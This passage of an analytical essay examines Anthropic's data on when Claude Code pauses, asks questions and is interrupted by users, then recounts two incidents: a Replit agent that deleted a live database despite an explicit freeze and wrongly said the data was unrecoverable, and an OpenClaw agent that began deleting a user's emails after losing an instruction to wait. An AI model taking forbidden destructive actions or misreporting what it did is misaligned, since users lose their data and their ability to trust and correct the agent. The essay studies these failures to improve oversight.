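Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request, though some of the choices it offered will also have done this. Another third were to get diagnostic information or access, which an agent may need even when it understands the request. How often an agent stops is therefore a poor measure of how often it is unsure what the user wants.

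The reasons for interrupting are just as mixed. Many of the corrections were presumably for misreadings, but others supplied technical facts that the agent had no way of knowing. People changed the requirements in only 5% of interruptions, but they may change their minds more often than that, since they can also wait until the agent has finished and then ask for something different.

Anthropic suggests that the rise in Claude's questions on harder tasks shows that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 complex tasks have vague instructions. One agent asks about 160 of the vague tasks and none of the clear ones. Another asks about 160 tasks chosen at random, which on average would include 32 vague ones and 128 clear ones. Counting questions can't distinguish between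 these agents, but Matsnev's experiments could, because Matsnev knew which tasks were incomplete.

Anthropic notes that product features, such as the plans Claude Code presents for approval, may also affect how often it stops.

### When people step in

People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. But experienced users also let it work without approving each action more often. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

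Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each step before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervise. The default settings also require approval, so some of the change may come from people discovering that they can turn approval off.

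Interruptions reveal only the problems that people notice in time. A typical turn of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that misreads a request at the start of a 45-minute turn can do a lot of work based on the mistake before anyone sees the result.

Among Anthropic staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to staff paying less attention. But Claude also judged whether those tasks had succeeded, and a model may miss a misreading that the person who made the request would recognise.

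Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. These are probably overestimates, because the classifier sometimes falsely detected human involvement.

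Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. As in the voicemail example, these actions need a stricter standard than the rest. Some of the actions may have been part of tests, which Anthropic couldn't always distinguish from real use.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It advises against requiring people to approve every action because it thinks this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. It cares more about whether people can see what an agent is doing and intervene when they need to. The usage data are consistent with this advice but don't test it, because Anthropic didn't compare the harm done under different kinds of supervision.

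### Two agents that deleted things

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming tools company. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the contents of the application's live database. It also told him, incorrectly, that the data was unrecoverable.

The instruction was clear, and the agent later acknowledged breaking it, so the most likely explanation is a bad decision rather than a misunderstanding of what Lemkin wanted. That isn't certain, because a language model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what produced the action, and the agent may have treated that particular command as outside the freeze. Either way, better tracking of Lemkin's intent would have been an unreliable remedy. The agent needed a barrier it couldn't override. Replit's chief executive,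 Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a different failure in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the earlier part of the conversation to make room, and by Yue's account the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

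Here the agent's belief was wrong because, once the instruction had disappeared, it had no record that Yue wanted it to wait. A belief tracker would have kept that evidence in its probabilities. A language-model agent can do the equivalent by storing standing instructions where condensing the conversation can't remove them. The small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it never filled the agent's memory.

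Training either agent to ask when unsure might not have helped, because Lemkin had already answered the question his agent would have asked, and Yue's agent had lost its only reason to ask. A lock on deletion that the agent couldn't control would have protected both the database and the inbox.
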